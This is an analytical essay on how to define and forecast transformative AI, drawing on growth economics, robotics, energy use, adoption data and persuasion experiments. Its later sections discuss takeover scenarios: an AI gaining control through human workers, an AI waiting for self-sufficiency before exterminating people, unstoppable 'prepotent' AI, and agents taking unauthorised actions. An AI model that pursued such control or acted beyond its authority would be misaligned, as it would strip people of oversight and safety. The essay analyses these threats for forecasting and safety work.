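*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) proposes a way round this problem. It starts from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. Suppose workers accept a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying each year only if it pays $1,370 more a year. Then 10,000 such workers would together receive $13.7 million for one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million in 2024.

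People who die lose everything they expected to enjoy in the rest of their lives, including new products, clean air and political freedom. What they will pay for safety therefore reflects all of it, and no statistician has to list the goods or weight them. But the payment also depends on how much a dollar matters to them. A rich person may pay more for safety simply because money is less scarce. The relation is

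value of a statistical life = expected lifetime welfare / value of one more dollar of spending

Nobody can observe the value of an extra dollar directly, but interest rates show how fast it changes. If people could earn 5% on their savings and still chose not to save more, a dollar next year must be worth correspondingly less to them than a dollar now. This gives

growth in lifetime welfare = growth in the value of a statistical life + ρ − i

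where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience and i is the interest rate. Preliminary slides by Trammell and Jones, from March 2026, apply the formula to the United States. Between 1940 and 2024, the value of a statistical life grew by 6.0% a year in current dollars. Adding 1% for impatience and subtracting an average interest rate of 4.7% gives welfare growth of 2.3% a year, or nearly a sevenfold rise over the whole period. The conventional method, which feeds growth in consumption through a fixed formula for how much people enjoy it, gives only about a doubling.

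The method works well for string quartets, but its results are sensitive to small errors in the inputs. An error of one percentage point in any of the three inputs changes estimated welfare growth by one point a year, which changes the final answer by a factor of about 2.3 over 84 years. Trammell and Jones report that if the correct interest rate is four points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime welfare has fallen by more than half since 1940. Their main estimate adds only one point to the Treasury bill rate, and even this implies that welfare has declined by about 0.5% a year since 1980. Some people would find that believable and others absurd, and we can't yet tell from this measure who is right.

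The value of life would also be an odd indicator for AI. It depends on what people expect from the rest of their lives, so it could rise because they believed in a wonderful future that never came. If an AI passed the point of no return without workers knowing, they would go on asking for the same extra pay for dangerous work. Estimates of the value of life also come from slow studies of wages and workplace deaths, so they are unsuitable for settling a bet about next year.

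Trammell doubts that any single replacement for GDP would serve every purpose. He suggests energy use for some questions and the value of life for others. But he thinks that if people's spending roughly follows their attention, real GDP growth may be a fair measure of how fast the world *feels* like it is changing.

### Using growth to settle forecasts

Despite these faults, a bet about growth is much easier to settle than one about intelligence. Statistical offices publish growth figures on a schedule and explain how they calculate them, and their staff have no particular stake in arguments about AI. A forecast that world output will grow by 30% in at least one year before 2035 can be proved wrong, whereas someone who predicts only that AI will "transform the economy" by then will nearly always find something to point to as evidence.

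Putting numbers on a forecast also makes people explain how they think events will unfold. Kokotajlo had often heard that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 must also give nearly a 50% chance to 8% world growth by 2025. To reject this inference, he had to describe a sequence of events in which powerful AI arrived while growth stayed normal, and others could then dispute each step. People rarely give so much detail when they forecast "human-level AI", because they can agree on the forecast while imagining very different consequences.

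World growth of 30% would be strong evidence of a transformation, since nothing like it has ever happened, but its absence would be much weaker evidence against one. Trammell thinks machines will probably automate everything eventually, yet he sees only about an even chance that real GDP growth will ever exceed ten times its present rate. If he is right, a forecaster who correctly predicted full automation could easily lose a bet that growth would reach Cotra's threshold.

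Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because of offshore oil, so a growth forecast that any single country could satisfy would already have come true without AI. A forecast for the whole world avoids this problem. It should also specify which organisation's figures count and whether later revisions can change the result, because a threshold such as three times normal productivity growth is low enough that a revision could decide the outcome.

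## Physical capacity: robots, energy and self-sustaining machines

Physical measures count things such as robots, factories and units of energy, so falling prices don't distort them as they do GDP. The most demanding physical milestone is reached when machines no longer need people.

### A self-sufficient AI population

Ajeya Cotra proposed the *self-sufficient AI population* as a milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. It is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, robots and industry that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person died at once. Her earlier definition of transformative AI concerned economic growth.

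To keep running, the AI systems would first need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips, and to replace whatever wore out. To grow, the systems could start by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips, but those gains would run out. They would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to replace scarce materials, cope with their own pollution and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks today's AI systems are clearly nowhere near able to do all this.

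Reaching the milestone takes deployment as well as ability. Suppose an AI could run every power station, but companies still employed human repair crews. If the crews died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the power failed. Cotra considers it an advantage that her milestone depends on deployment. She expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to race to automate their own work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about something important, and a forecast of ability alone would hide that disagreement.

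Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed a similar test as a definition of AGI in December 2024. According to Coinlive, he would count an AI as an AGI if, given a robot body, it could carry on civilisation by itself after all humans had disappeared. He saw this as separating a tool that constantly relies on people from a self-sufficient form of life, though he admitted that it would be very hard to measure. His definition assumes the robot body and concerns only what the AI can do, while Cotra's also requires the robots, mines and factories to exist already. A brilliant AI in a world with few robots could therefore meet his definition years before it met hers.

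### Why two forecasts are 40 years apart

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and that it is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years when he debated Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). His median was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen. Many disputes about AGI come from differing definitions, but Cotra and Lee were using the same one.

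Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is poor control, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also far behind ours. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a cut finger heals by itself.

Lee is also concerned about repairs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. But if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week, the robot has done only about $5,000 worth of work, which has to cover the repair and part of the purchase price. Lee expects that even with a good prototype, companies would need another 10 to 20 years to put hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots to work.

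Missing knowledge could cause further delay. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because so much of what the workers know has never been written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on this work before then, because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip plants, where a shortage of production gives companies a good reason to pay for automation, than for the thousands of obscure suppliers the plants depend on.

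### How fast machines could build more machines

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call growth in which machines build more machines an *industrial explosion*. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, they expect it to begin with AI directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Once robots replaced the workers, the stock of machinery might reproduce itself about once a year with existing physical technology. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks. That last estimate is much more speculative because it relies on analogies with living things and on technology nobody has built.

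If machinery makes its own value in new machinery each year, and the new machinery starts work at the beginning of the next year, the stock doubles yearly. Less favourable assumptions lengthen the doubling time. In this simple example, each row adds an assumption to those above it:

| Assumption | Growth of the stock | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery makes its own value in new machinery every year | 100% a year | 1 year |
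| A tenth of the machinery wears out each year | 90% a year | 1.1 years |
| Half of all output goes to consumers instead | 40% a year | 2.1 years |
| Machinery takes two years to make its own value | 15% a year | 5 years |

Wear has little effect when machines reproduce quickly, but in the last row it offsets two-fifths of the new machinery. Even 15% annual growth is faster than any large economy has sustained for long.

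Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimated the real rate from American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter needs electricity, ore and machinery, and the makers of the machinery need aluminium. Binder used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast all these industries could expand together if robots supplied the labour. He found that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

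Today's economy can't do this because extra factories would have nobody to work in them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Binder assumes no new inventions and no superintelligence, so all the growth in his calculation comes from copying. On this view, once AI can do people's jobs, the pace of change depends on the number of robots and factories, and smarter AI is not essential. More machines would also relieve the shortage of physical output that limits growth in Kording and Marinescu's model.

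People might still have to make some of the parts. Binder argues that if they had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. He expects AI to have taken over the remaining tasks by then, but if it had not, production could grow only as fast as people's output on those tasks. The calculation assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining jobs and are in the right places, but Lee points out that a mine in Chile may need somebody on site.

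Lee thinks automation will probably cover 95 to 99% of many jobs and leave people to do the rest. By Binder's reasoning, that could still allow production to grow 20- to 100-fold. The world could therefore change as much as it did in the industrial revolution without ever having a self-sufficient AI population, so Lee's median of 50 years is not a forecast of when AI will transform the economy.

Raw materials could also limit growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, but he notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth little. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion*, a more technical version of his argument, replied that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would presumably recycle these metals and use less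 of them, but tables from 2017 can't show how easily they could do so.

A person who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables give a maximum speed for an economy that has already replaced its workers with robots. Binder needs a separate argument that AI able to do every remote job could also do physical work. He points out that people have operated machines remotely since the 1940s, and have even performed surgery this way, so a machine under good enough control can do skilled work.

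### Robots in late 2026

AI systems still control robots poorly when the work is unfamiliar. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI systems that operated a simulated humanoid robot in kitchens, bathrooms and other rooms. The best system succeeded in 80% of attempts at tasks it had trained on, but in only 25% of attempts at new tasks in familiar rooms. No system did better than 15.5% when both the tasks and the rooms were new, although only 11 tasks were of this kind.

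The robot's body was the same throughout, so the drop from 80% to 25% is evidence for Cotra's view that control is a major bottleneck. It doesn't count against Lee's concerns about durability, because simulated motors never wear out. Wang and colleagues also tried three of the systems on a real robot and the ranking was similar, which gives some reason to trust the simulation.

Other tests suggest that progress is quick on some physical tasks and slow on others. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), robots using a method to improve their own performance went from 0 to 86% success at stacking bowls and from 9% to 82% at fastening screws, in arrangements they had not seen before. But after the improvement they inserted a key only 18% of the time and never succeeded in putting away a laptop and headphones. Systems tested in *X2Real* (2026), another simulated benchmark, almost always failed to plug in a charger.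 People find these tasks easy, and an AI population without human help would face far harder ones every day.

Humanoid robots are also scarce. Manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, so this growth is weak evidence of demand for useful ones. Production of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, was doubling only every eight years.

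Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest components are precision reducers, gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current production would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. They conclude that manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

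In Binder's model of the transition, robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years. Denain and Rivière's estimate differs partly because they assume ordinary human engineers and workers build the factories, and largely leave out robots that help make more robots. Their estimate is therefore a better guide to the first few years, before there are enough capable robots to affect construction much.

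### Energy use

Almost everything in an industrial explosion would need energy, so some people prefer to measure energy use. Toner gives the example of civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. She finds energy use more helpful than economic statistics, which might not show a huge transformation.

The growth in her example would be unmistakable, but it could not last long on Earth. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. At tenfold growth a year, the economy would reach that limit in about three and a half years.

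A slower rise in electricity generation could be informative much sooner. In Binder's model, American generation would double in about four years if AGI arrived today, and again in the two years after that. That is about 19% a year at first, compared with recent world growth of about 3 or 4%. But China's generation roughly doubled between 2003 and 2009 because of ordinary industrialisation, so fast growth in a single country could be a false alarm.

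AI's own electricity use is easier to track, since large data centres are visible from space. At the end of November 2026, the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, whose computing hardware could draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, was second at 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene was third at 824 MW. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks had a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts (GW) including cooling, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity, so these sites probably use around 0.4% of the world's electricity.

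These figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that about four-fifths of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and in early November it still ranked Colossus 2 second. Company announcements can be even harder to interpret. OpenAI said in April that it had reached its goal of 10 GW of computing capacity in the United States, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that it had contracted for 3 GW of that in the previous 90 days, so the total includes data centres that may not be operating yet.

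Getting electricity to the sites has become a serious constraint. The Memphis grid could not supply Colossus 2, so its owner bought a disused power station in Mississippi and installed gas turbines, according to 24.KG's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений*. OpenAI plans to lease a site in Ohio with an initial capacity of 4.25 GW. Gulf News' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* reports that the developers will build at least 10 GW of new generation to power it. Chips are also scarce. Cotra says AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips.

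Energy is a poor measure of what AI can do. The New Carlisle data center can draw 26% more power than the one in Abilene, but it has 20% less computing capacity because its chips do less work per unit of energy. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better chips could eventually do around a million times as many calculations with the same energy, and they think more efficient software could multiply that gain by about ten trillion. They call their essay a rough research note, but even if those figures are far too high, AI could improve enormously without using more energy.

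Some harms would also need very little electricity. In *Import AI 467* (2026), Clark describes a prototype computer virus that uses AI to spread and runs on the processors of the machines it infects. An outbreak might do great damage without visibly affecting electricity statistics.

### Control without independence

Self-sufficiency is an odd milestone for AI risk because no human ruler has ever met it. Dictators depend on other people to grow their food and fight their wars. An AI could likewise pay, persuade or command people to do its physical work, and it might gain control long before it could survive without them.

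Cotra agrees that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for essential physical tasks, and she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place. Her milestone is more closely connected to human extinction than to takeover, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. An AI that values its own survival and understands its situation therefore has a reason to wait, but this gives no protection against an AI that lacks either trait, or against people who use AI to make a weapon.

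Lee thinks an AI model could in theory run a whole society by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces. He expects this to become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to cooperate. Refusal would matter only if enough people did it at once, and they might never have an obvious reason to refuse if the AI employed them through ordinary companies.

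Physical measures are therefore unreliable warnings of lost control. They are much better for defining an extreme change, since Cotra and Lee could disagree by decades about when it will happen while meaning the same thing. The time needed to build factories and make components helps predict how fast robots could spread once they are useful, but it doesn't help much to predict when that will be.

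Energy and robot production are also good measures for settling forecasts if everyone agrees on the data beforehand. Self-sufficiency is a poor one because nobody can carry out Cotra's test. She expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are essential. Companies could test parts of the system by running a power station or chip plant for several months with no staff on site or on call, but success at each plant separately wouldn't prove that the whole system could keep running without people.

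For a more useful warning, Cotra proposes tracking how many people AI systems still need. She guesses the number is now in the tens of millions. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI would need to coerce or recruit only a small group, so the danger would be much greater even though the AI still wasn't self-sufficient. To track this, researchers would have to map the work that people and machines do at each stage of production, from mines to data centres, and update the map as automation spread.

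## Social capacity: adoption, institutions and power

An AI system could change how people live and who makes their decisions even if it still needs people to run its power stations. Forecasters can measure this change in three ways. *Adoption* is how many people and organisations use AI, and how much they use it. *Reorganisation* is how far companies, laws and public bodies have changed to work with AI. *Power* is how much AI systems, or the people who own them, determine what happens.

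A hospital could score very differently on the three measures. If every doctor uses AI to transcribe notes, adoption is complete, but the hospital works much as before. If the hospital lets software read scans without a doctor and changes its staffing and insurance to match, it has reorganised. If the software's supplier in effect decides who gets treatment, and nobody at the hospital can overrule or replace it, power has also shifted to the supplier.

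### Why Kapoor and Narayanan expect change to take decades

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, and it changed world politics almost at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. In their view, no level of ability would stand out as decisive, and a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

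They expect this because a technology affects society in stages. Someone invents a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. The examples in this table come from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, and a different kind of evidence suits each stage:

| Stage | Example | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks |
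| Products | An AI code editor | Experiments on whether the product helps its users |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys of use |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics |

With electricity, computers and the internet, the whole process took decades. A forecaster who extrapolates benchmark scores has evidence about the first stage only.

Better AI wouldn't remove all the delays in the later stages. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which Kapoor and Narayanan think people shouldn't allow. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

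For the same reason, they think OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world rather than a system, so nobody could check it in a laboratory. They like the definition's focus on impact, but it can't help anyone anticipate that impact, because nobody can tell whether a system meets it until diffusion has finished.

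Kapoor and Narayanan's other main argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates capability from power. Capability is the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, while power is the ability to modify one's environment. An AI that could manage a bank's money very well has no power over the money until somebody gives it access. They conclude that AI's effects depend on its power, not its intelligence. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can limit what AI systems control, using audits, monitoring, restricted access and mechanisms that shut a system down when it crosses a safety threshold.

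The distinction is useful, but the conclusion also depends on a prediction about how people will behave. Kapoor and Narayanan expect companies to have strong business reasons to supervise their AI. Yet they say that if a person has to approve every decision, the approval usually becomes a formality, or a less safe competitor wins. Audits and monitoring take less time and money than approving every decision, but they still take some, so competition could weaken them too.

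### Effects that arrive before broad adoption

AI companies, and probably their suppliers, adopt AI much faster than the economy as a whole. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, it could improve a great deal while most businesses are still learning to use an older version.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't think recursive self-improvement would get round the delays, because an AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. In a September 2025 guide to their argument, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if developers achieved it. The speedup METR later found at Anthropic doesn't show that anyone has achieved it, but it makes "nowhere close" harder to defend.

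Harm can also come early. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. He accepts that its effects on jobs have been slow but expects its dangers to spread quickly, especially in computer security and biology. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They say their argument about misuse was always separate and depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders.

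They would rather strengthen defences throughout society than try to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands, since the core techniques are well known and rival countries can catch up within months. But the defenders are mostly hospitals, utilities and government departments, which do have to go through organisational adoption. The slow diffusion that delays AI's benefits could therefore also leave them exposed for longer.

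Another objection, from *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that slow adoption reveals something about institutions but little about the technology. That is true, but anyone forecasting a change in society has to forecast how institutions will behave. The objection matters more for dangers that don't depend on an institution choosing to use AI.

### What the adoption figures show

The available figures on AI adoption seem to conflict. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025. But the US Census Bureau's survey found that the share of firms using AI rose only from about 18% to 22% between November 2025 and July 2026. In August 2026, the consultancy McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their profits, the same share as a year earlier.

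These figures can all be right because they count different things. Somebody who asks ChatGPT for one recipe counts as a weekly user. They can start for free and without permission, while a firm may have to choose a supplier, protect its customers' data and train its staff.

Many people can also use AI for only a small share of their work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites figures from August 2024, when about 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. For instance, if 40% of workers use AI for 5% of their working hours, it assists with 2% of all working hours.

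The Census figure has a different problem, since each firm counts once whatever its size. In an economy with one firm of 10,000 people and 99 firms of ten, adoption by the large firm alone would cover 1% of firms but 91% of workers. Most American firms are small, so the Census figure could miss rapid change at large ones.

McKinsey's figure is the share of companies reporting *any* effect on profits, so it would stay flat if the same companies went from a tiny gain to a large one. It could also stay flat because competition forces companies to pass the gains on to customers, or because AI speeds up work that wasn't holding the business back. *AI as Normal Technology* gives legal services as an example of a field where higher productivity can lead to an arms race with little benefit to society.

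Kapoor and Narayanan warn against reading too much into ChatGPT's early growth. It reached 100 million users in about two months, but they attribute this to curious people trying something new, and note that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. That part of their argument no longer holds up well, because weekly users then quadrupled in a little over a year.

Their more basic point, that deploying a technology does not mean people will widely use it, has held up better. For nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 then began choosing the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically. Most people had been slow to use the better technology, but OpenAI removed much of the delay by changing its product.

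Medicine shows that a profession can adopt AI faster than it reorganises its work. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, yet has hired 55% more radiologists.

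If the share of American firms using AI in the Census data kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% by about March 2031. But adoption often speeds up in the middle, and eight months of data is too little to tell whether it will take ten years or forty. So the case for "decades" still depends mostly on evidence from earlier technologies.

No comparable statistic exists for reorganisation. Researchers could count the kinds of decision that the law lets AI make without human approval, or the insurance policies that cover its mistakes. Institutions can respond to AI without adopting it. In 2026, before AI had visibly changed economic output, unauthorised actions by AI agents led companies to pause some work and governments to open inquiries.

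### Human success as a collective achievement

Research on human evolution offers another reason to look beyond individual intelligence. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people dominate the planet mainly because they learn from one another and build on what earlier generations knew. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, in an area where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate nardoo, a fern they had seen local people eat, but skipped preparation steps that make it safe. The explorers were no less intelligent than the local people, but they lacked knowledge that had built up over many generations and that no individual could have worked out in time.

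Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich call a society that learns in this way a "collective brain". In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), they argue that most inventions come from luck, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. How fast a society innovates then depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they learn from one another, and how varied their attempts are.

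In an experiment that Muthukrishna and colleagues published in 2014, participants recreated an image with unfamiliar software and then left advice for the next "generation". Skill rose over ten generations when each person could learn from five predecessors, but not when each could learn from only one.

This helps explain how societies changed so much over the 20,000 years when, as Vinding noted, human brains hardly changed. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system that includes people and their environment, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). Kapoor and Narayanan similarly say that modern people are, in a sense, superintelligent compared with people who lived before modern technology.

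Like Bostrom's example of the 400 chip engineers, these arguments count against using one person's intelligence as the standard, but they don't show that cognitive ability is unimportant. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, yet they have never built up anything like human technology, so a collective brain seems to need members with certain abilities.

AI systems could also form a collective brain, and in some ways a better one. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all starting with the same skills. Teaching a second human surgeon takes about as long as teaching the first, whereas copying a trained model takes minutes. AI systems have also absorbed a great deal of human culture from their training text.

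Copies of one AI model tend to have the same blind spots, so a million copies might explore fewer ideas than a million people. Copies also can't easily share what they learn. Kapoor and Narayanan describe an AI that works out how to use a new software library with one user's help. The next user has to give the same help again unless the developer retrains the AI. Copies can leave written notes for one another, as people do, but the skill doesn't spread until retraining, when every copy gets it at once.

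The research on culture is an argument against measuring individual intelligence, but a much weaker one against measuring intelligence in general. It suggests measuring what a population of AI systems can do together, including how quickly one system's discovery becomes available to the rest. A model could become much more powerful without improving on any test if its copies learned to share what they found.

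### AI that people could not stop

A measure of collective ability still doesn't reveal who is in control. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, propose a target that concerns control directly. They call an AI technology *prepotent* if deploying it would meet two conditions:

- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
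- No group of people could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them suddenly agreed that they should.

The first condition is roughly Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that people can't stop, though they might still be able to steer it.

Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that could make AI prepotent. It might do science and engineering better than the world's top experts working together. It might copy itself and use up resources too quickly for people to respond, much as a virus can kill an animal without being more intelligent. Or it might persuade nations to give up control of their resources. To show how much harm words can do, they note that one man's speeches did much to bring about the Holocaust.

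An AI would not need all of these abilities, and copying itself quickly does not require broad intelligence. Critch and Krueger therefore look for the smallest sets of abilities that could threaten human survival, rather than starting from superintelligence.

They also allow for AI that becomes prepotent after its release. It might become unstoppable gradually, as it gains abilities or as people come to depend on it, so testing it before release wouldn't be enough. They list failing to recognise prepotence in time as one way a catastrophe could begin.

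Prepotence defines an irreversible loss of control more precisely than intelligence does, but the second condition is very demanding. An AI that still relied on human workers could be stopped if they all refused to work before it did something irreversible. A small group that used AI to rule everyone else could also be stopped if everyone agreed, including the rulers. Neither AI would count as prepotent, although most people might have lost any realistic chance of changing the outcome. The point of no return could therefore come well before prepotence.

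Critch and Krueger acknowledge a related case, in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every stage but never does. It would help forecasters to ask what people are likely to agree on, as well as what they could do if they agreed. The unanimity condition would also make a forecast of prepotence almost impossible to settle, because nobody can get all of humanity to agree and then see whether the AI stops.

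### Persuasion experiments

Researchers can measure some of the abilities that might make AI hard to stop, such as persuasion. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They thought people were already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, and that being slower than AI didn't matter for most real-world tasks.

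*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with several groups of skilled people, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

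The human persuaders had good reason to try hard because the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
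| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

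The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached group. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

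This is some evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's view that human slowness rarely matters. It is also a problem for forecasts based on intelligence, because the AI gained influence by producing more claims, without having to reason better than a champion debater. Still, the AI needed considerable ability to match the coached debaters at their own speed, and speed is part of what makes a mind effective.

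In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control group, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. This shows that the AI could influence what people did as well as what they said. It doesn't refute Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, however, because many people give to charity willingly. Kapoor and Narayanan had already made the same objection to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the experiments didn't compare the AI with skilled people using AI, which is the comparison that matters most to Kapoor and Narayanan.

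Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. One conversation therefore gives an AI little lasting power, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of regular conversations would last or add up.

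Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. If only some campaigns or governments can use the best systems, they gain an advantage over their rivals. If everyone can use them, the companies that build them gain power, because they can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. Cheap persuasion could also spread power by helping small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents.

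An AI's influence also depends on how many people it can reach. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, with paid participants. Most campaigners would struggle to get that much of a voter's attention, but a company whose chatbot people already consult every day would not. Forecasters of a shift in power could therefore track how often people ask each company's AI for advice before making important decisions, and how easily they could switch to another.

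## How the predicted date depends on what is predicted

In 2023, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of doing so in every occupation only by 2116. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) got both dates from one survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading venues.

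The task question asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The occupation question asked when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people. Both questions included instructions to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

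A machine that can do every task in a surgeon's job can presumably do the job, so the two dates ought to be close. They have been decades apart in every round:

| Survey | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

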